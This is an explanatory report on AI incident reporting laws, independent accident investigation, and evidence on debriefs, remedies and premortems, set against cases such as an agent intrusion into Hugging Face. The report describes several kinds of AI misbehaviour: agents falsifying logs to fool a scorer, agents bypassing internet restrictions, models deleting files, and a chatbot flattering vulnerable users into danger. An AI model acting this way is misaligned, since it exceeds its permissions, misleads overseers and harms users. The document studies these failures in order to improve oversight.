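| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
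| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
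- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading control.

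The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the code, a developer has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

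These rules don't clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It injured nobody, so in California only the deception category might apply. The agents tried to falsify their records, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this counts as deceiving the developer.

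In Europe, the intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the main model. The duties may still apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and had gone on sale two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If they did, the five-day reporting period would have run from about 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. California's law, by contrast, also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

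New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but New York's period starts only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. A company that takes a month to make that determination could report later in New York than in California and still claim to have met both deadlines.

The wiki posts probably fall outside all four sets of rules, as The Next Web concludes for the EU code. The Australian case might count as a cybersecurity breach under that code. If so, OpenAI had already missed the five-day reporting limit by 10 September, even if it learned of the access as late as 31 August. But it would have owed that report to European authorities. None of these rules requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes do.

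### A flattering model under each law

In an invented case, a company releases an update on 1 June that makes its chatbot praise whatever a distressed user has decided to do. Staff confirm the pattern on 5 June. On 12 June a doctor in Lyon writes that a patient is in intensive care after the chatbot congratulated her on stopping her medication. On 20 June a family in Madrid reports that a man has died after similar conversations.

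On 5 June, none of these rules require the company to tell anyone. The company knows the model is encouraging vulnerable people to make dangerous choices, but it does not know of anyone who has been hurt. A report to the authorities would be most useful at this stage, because other developers could check their own models before somebody dies.

The letter from Lyon changes the legal position in Europe. The AI Act covers harm that a model causes indirectly, and the code explicitly covers mental as well as physical health. A company that has signed the code must send its first report on the patient by 27 June, and on the death in Madrid by 30 June. A reasonable suspicion that the chatbot was responsible is enough to require a report. But the company decides what it reasonably suspects, and it could argue that both people were already ill, as a developer might when defending a lawsuit over a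 death.

If the same things happened in Sacramento and Buffalo, the company would probably owe no report under either state's law. Nobody has stolen the model, the company has not lost control of it, and the model has not deceived its developer. Even 60 deaths over several months might not qualify, because they would not arise from a single incident and SB 53 does not include flattery in its list of conduct. The lawmakers' definition works reasonably well for the catastrophes they were concerned with, but it leaves out the kind of failure that released chatbots have most visibly had.

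Lawmakers could add a lower category of report. Developers would file a short notice within, say, 30 days of rolling back or restricting a released model because it was endangering people's health, whether or not anyone had been hurt. A rollback is a good trigger because it is easy to date and hard to hide from users. But a company might delay a rollback to avoid filing the notice, so the form should be short and the penalty for filing late should far outweigh any embarrassment from filing.

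### Should AI have its own accident investigators?

After an incident is reported to an authority, someone still has to find out why it happened. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this, and it is separate from the regulator that licenses aircraft and airlines. The board can demand evidence. It publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or force the regulator to act.

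The Hugging Face reviews are a good argument for something similar. OpenAI decided which dates and questions outsiders could examine, and it excluded questions about its own decisions. A body with legal powers could have interviewed the staff on call on 27 June and read the messages that led to the restart on 7 July. It could also compare companies and notice when several have made the same mistake, which a developer can't do by reviewing only its own failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI developers, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers.

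Companies object that investigators would expose trade secrets, unrepaired security holes and users' private conversations. These concerns are real, but they are mainly reasons to limit what investigators publish, not what they can see. The METR and Redwood team worked this way on a small scale, reading unredacted transcripts and publishing a selection. If a public body investigates, it should have the final say over what to leave out, after hearing the company's objections. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. That would help outside researchers, but it could give attackers detailed instructions.

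Legal liability is harder to deal with, because it gives staff good reason to say little. The Next Web reports that 15 American states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the hack, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers, and American courts often protect work done for lawyers from disclosure. In aviation, American law partly solves this problem by barring courts from using the NTSB's conclusions about cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. An AI investigator would need a similar rule, although the family in Madrid might reasonably feel that they need an official finding about the chatbot in court.

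There are also few people who can do the work, and the organisations that might investigate incidents already test models for the companies involved. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the test that led to the intrusion, and its staff then helped investigate what Sol and the other model had done. Aviation keeps inspection and investigation separate because an investigator may have to conclude that an earlier inspection missed something. METR's two roles are not evidence that it was biased.

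A new body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. It could borrow another practice from the NTSB, which lets manufacturers and airlines supply technical specialists during an investigation but keeps them out of the final analysis. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers could explain how their systems work without deciding what the report concludes.

Records of AI incidents are also less dependable than those in aviation, because agents can falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries that agents had planted as experiments. All the ones they found were small and easy to spot. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems. Investigators could require this protection before trusting a company's evidence.

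The last objection is that reports would pile up unread. If one chatbot had 200 million conversations a day, and one in a million contained a failure serious enough to report, the company would file 200 reports a day, or 73,000 a year. At two hours per report, the investigators would need about 80 full-time staff for that company alone. They could use AI to sort the reports, but the METR and Redwood team's experience with AI readers is a reason to have people check the results.

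Investigators don't need to read every report. A random 1% would take one person most of a year to read, and would show which kinds of failure were common. They could fully investigate perhaps 20 incidents a year, chosen for how much harm they did or how poorly they were understood. The investigators should choose these incidents themselves, because a developer would have a reason to steer them away from any in which its managers had ignored a warning.

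## Is there evidence that plans, rehearsals and reviews work?

Even an accurate investigation prevents nothing if the developer's staff keep working as before. Researchers have studied whether reviews change what people do, but mostly with soldiers, students and hospital staff. There is fairly good evidence that short discussions after a task improve performance, less evidence on long investigations and premortems, and very little on AI developers.

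### Short debriefs

An after-action review, or debrief, is a guided discussion in which people go over something they have just done and plan how to do it better. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 when three samples with extremely large effects were left out.

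Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their main result as an improvement of about 25%. This figure matches a change in rank, not a 25% reduction in mistakes. With an effect size of 0.67, an average participant who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who did not, instead of 50%.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect of 0.79. They counted several kinds of training result, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Both effects are large for something so brief, since the debriefs in the earlier analysis averaged 18 minutes.

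Many of the studies did not assign people at random, so the teams that held debriefs may have been better to begin with. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people only with themselves, so practice could explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the effect was slightly larger, at 0.72, in the 17 samples with a separate control group. The choice of measure mattered more, with an effect of 1.07 for subjective ratings of performance and 0.58 for objective measures. An Australian Catholic University guide for teachers of health professionals gives the 2013 analysis a modest quality rating because the studies varied so much in design and results.

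Forty of the samples came from simulations and only six from real work, where the effect was 0.56. This is good evidence for holding a discussion after a tabletop exercise but much weaker evidence for the exercise itself, because the researchers tested the discussion and not whether a rehearsal helps in a real emergency.

The findings also can't settle the dispute over blameless reviews, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only debriefs meant for learning, not punishment. They found a much larger effect with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator.

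These results should transfer best to the people who respond to incidents. In every incident, a duty team saves logs, sets a severity level and calls a manager, so it can practise the same steps and improve. Launch decisions are less frequent, and the next one may involve a different model with a different fault. An 18-minute discussion is also very different from a month-long review that has to reconstruct what dozens of people knew.

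### Strong and weak remedies

Hospital investigations resemble AI reviews more closely because they are slow, follow a serious harm and are meant to change the system. There is less evidence that they succeed. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes that researchers have questioned whether root cause analysis prevents similar events, although authorities still recommend it.

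Researchers have more often examined what the investigators recommend. Many of them rank remedies with a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, based on how much each remedy relies on people to behave differently. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* uses an adapted version with three levels:

- **Strong** remedies work with little change in people's behaviour. An example is an electronic form that lets only doctors above a certain rank authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team.
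- **Medium** remedies change policies, guidelines or working practices, for example by standardising how staff communicate.
- **Weak** remedies, such as training, work only if people remember them and act on them.

For the email assistant that deleted a contract, the strongest remedy would be to remove permanent deletion from the product. A confirmation screen that the assistant cannot bypass would also count as strong, a new test before each launch as medium, and a reminder to take testers' reports seriously as weak. Researchers disagree about how to rate some remedies. New policies count as medium on this version of the scale, but *From safety science to operational reality* describes the original as putting administrative measures at the weak end.

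Incident investigations in healthcare rarely propose strong remedies. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations in many countries, classed fewer than 7% of recommendations as strong or aimed at the system. It suggests that investigators often lack training and that some of their methods direct attention towards individuals. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most proposed remedies were weak, vague or lacked a specific action. *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* cites a similar finding by Kellogg and colleagues, who judged most proposed solutions unlikely to prevent future mistakes.

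These studies all graded remedies by how well they should work. None counted later accidents at the hospitals, so they are evidence of poor recommendations and only indirectly of poor results. Even a strong remedy can fail if the investigators misunderstood the cause of the accident.

AI companies probably also tend to choose weak remedies, since the habit comes from people and organisations and has little to do with medicine. A reminder takes almost no effort and offends nobody, while a block on releases may need an executive's approval and annoy the product team.

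### The remedies in three AI reviews

The table grades the main remedies that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic promised after three incidents in 2025. The grades are judgements based on each company's public statements. The table excludes immediate repairs, such as the rollback of GPT-4o, because those dealt only with the fault at hand.

| Review | Promised remedy | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flattery in GPT-4o | Sycophancy tests before launch | Medium | Someone still has to act on a bad score |
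| OpenAI, flattery in GPT-4o | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Medium | The rules change, but managers still decide |
| OpenAI, flattery in GPT-4o | More weight for hands-on testing | Weak | Managers have to judge differently |
| xAI, Grok in May | No prompt changes without review | Strong if software enforces it, otherwise weak | A written rule already existed, and someone got round it |
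| xAI, Grok in May | Monitoring around the clock | Medium | Staff have to notice the problem and respond |
| xAI, Grok in May | Published system prompts | Weak | Outsiders have to spot the danger |
| Anthropic, faults in Claude | More sensitive evaluations | Medium | They find faults but do not stop them |
| Anthropic, faults in Claude | Continuous quality checks on the live service | Medium | They run automatically, but people have to respond |

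Most of these are better than telling staff to be careful. Software companies can run a test automatically thousands of times, so medium remedies take them less effort than they take a hospital. But only xAI's promise to prevent unreviewed changes could have been a strong remedy, depending on how the company carried it out. OpenAI could have made its sycophancy test a strong remedy by having software block the release of any version that failed, unless a named executive overrode it. It could also have stopped using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, which would have removed the suspected hazard.

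The scale needs some adjustment for AI. Retraining staff is a weak remedy because people forget, leave or get busy, but retraining a model changes every copy the developer runs, and the change persists between sessions. However, the new behaviour may not hold in unfamiliar situations, and the next round of training may undo it. Retraining a model therefore belongs in the middle of the scale unless something outside the model enforces the same limit. After GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files, OpenAI added both safety training and a check on deletion commands, and the check is much easier to rely on.

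### Do premortems improve prediction by 30%?

Articles on premortems often misreport the original experiment as showing that they improve prediction by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces the number to Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. They did not assess the quality of the reasons.

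The claim became stronger as other people repeated it. The original finding was about how many reasons people listed, so someone who lists 13 reasons instead of ten fits it even if the three extra reasons are wrong. Klein added accuracy to the claim in *Performing a Project Premortem*, where he wrote that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper on helping patients to stop smoking, goes further and credits the experiment with more accurate identification of the outcomes themselves.

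Later experiments show more clearly that premortems make people less confident in a plan. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing only its drawbacks or listing both its advantages and drawbacks. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for a possible security breach. Reducing confidence is useful if a launch team is overconfident, but a team can also lose confidence in a sound plan.

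The best evidence that premortems find better reasons a plan might fail comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method each team had used then scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario and only about 20 teams.

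Finding a risk is useful only if the team then changes something. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of a year-long project. On average, each team named 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce the risks. Teams often worried about excessive complexity, but few simplified their designs. A team launching an AI model could easily do the same by listing rushed testing as a danger without moving the launch date.

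*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a different drawback, found in four studies with 2,345 participants who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their confidence, but it also led them to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were mostly individuals with small personal stakes, so a professional team may behave differently. But an AI developer's staff might well write "users misused the model" when the useful answer is "we never tested it with those users". The person running the session can correct for this by asking what the team itself could have done about each reason.

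Some evidence for premortems comes from outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises. The teams committed fewer fouls when they used premortems than when they used the army's standard method, and they took no longer. The Energy Facility Contractors Group examined 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. It concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks, but the people who judged the method there also promoted it.

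A premortem is still worth an hour before a launch, partly because it gives later reviewers a dated list of the team's worries.

### Direct evidence on AI

No published study seems to compare AI developers who review their incidents well with those who do not, or to measure one developer's incidents before and after it changed its methods. Incident databases can't easily fill the gap because they collect cases that became public. To judge whether a company had become safer, a researcher would also need to know how many updates it released, how many people used them and how many faults its staff caught without disclosing them. A rise in reports could mean that the models had got worse, or only that more people were using them.

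Outsiders have checked whether companies kept some of their promises, such as OpenAI's promise about sycophancy tests and Anthropic's about its fourth safety level. These checks are useful, but they show only whether a company did what it said, and a company could run every test it promised without ever acting on the results.

The evidence on rehearsals is just as thin. Microsoft's technology chief credited preparation with speeding up the repair of Bing Chat, but that is one executive's opinion of his own company's work. METR and Redwood employees ran a much harder test when they attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring. Such an attack can reveal a flaw that a tabletop discussion would miss, but it can't show whether anyone would stop the model when an alarm sounds. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, on-call staff advised letting the run continue despite an alarm.

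### When a similar fault comes back

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all had similar failures more than once. It is tempting to conclude that their reviews achieved nothing, but a repeat is weak evidence on its own.

Suppose a company makes 40 changes to its models every quarter and 5% of them cause an incident, an average of two incidents a quarter. After a good review, it halves the risk to 2.5%. If it also starts making 120 changes a quarter, it will average three incidents, although each change is half as risky as before. Even if it kept to 40 changes, it would have a 64% chance of at least one incident in the next quarter. A quarter without incidents can also mislead people, because the company would have a 13% chance of having no incidents even if its review had achieved nothing. And since companies tend to hold reviews after unusually bad periods, the number of incidents will often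 fall afterwards whatever they do.

How long faults last may be a better measure of a review's effect than whether they return. The three faults in Claude in August and September 2025 lasted up to about 30, 8 and 18 days before Anthropic made the main corrections. The three changes that harmed Claude Code in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. There is no clear improvement, but six faults are too few to reveal a modest one, and the 34-day change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had promised better checks on its serving system after the 2025 faults, and in 2026 it quickly ruled that system out as the cause. The 2025 review may therefore have helped with the serving system but not with the rest of the product.

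A repeat incident is stronger evidence of an inadequate repair when little else has changed since the first. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, despite the repairs. Chance and a growing number of users are both poor explanations, so the repairs were clearly inadequate. An agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again that September, after the company had reviewed the intrusion. That is worrying, but to judge the earlier repairs, a reviewer would need to know whether the agent used a route they should have closed.

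It also matters whether the promised remedy was in place. After the first unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, in February 2025, xAI left the prompt open to others, which is about as clear a failure to learn as public evidence can provide. The July incident is more ambiguous, because the new monitoring team may have noticed the bad replies promptly but lacked the power to switch the bot off. If so, the remedy was incomplete, and the right response would be to keep monitoring and give the team that power.

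AI models make this harder because the same underlying problem can produce faults that look unrelated. OpenAI traced both GPT-4o's flattery and the later goblins to reward signals that encouraged behaviour nobody had intended. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI's record after April 2025 looks fairly good if a reviewer counts only flattery, but the problem came back at least twice if the reviewer counts every reward that taught a model the wrong thing. A sycophancy test could not have caught the goblins, but a rule that engineers must check what else a new reward signal favours might have caught both the flattery and the goblins.
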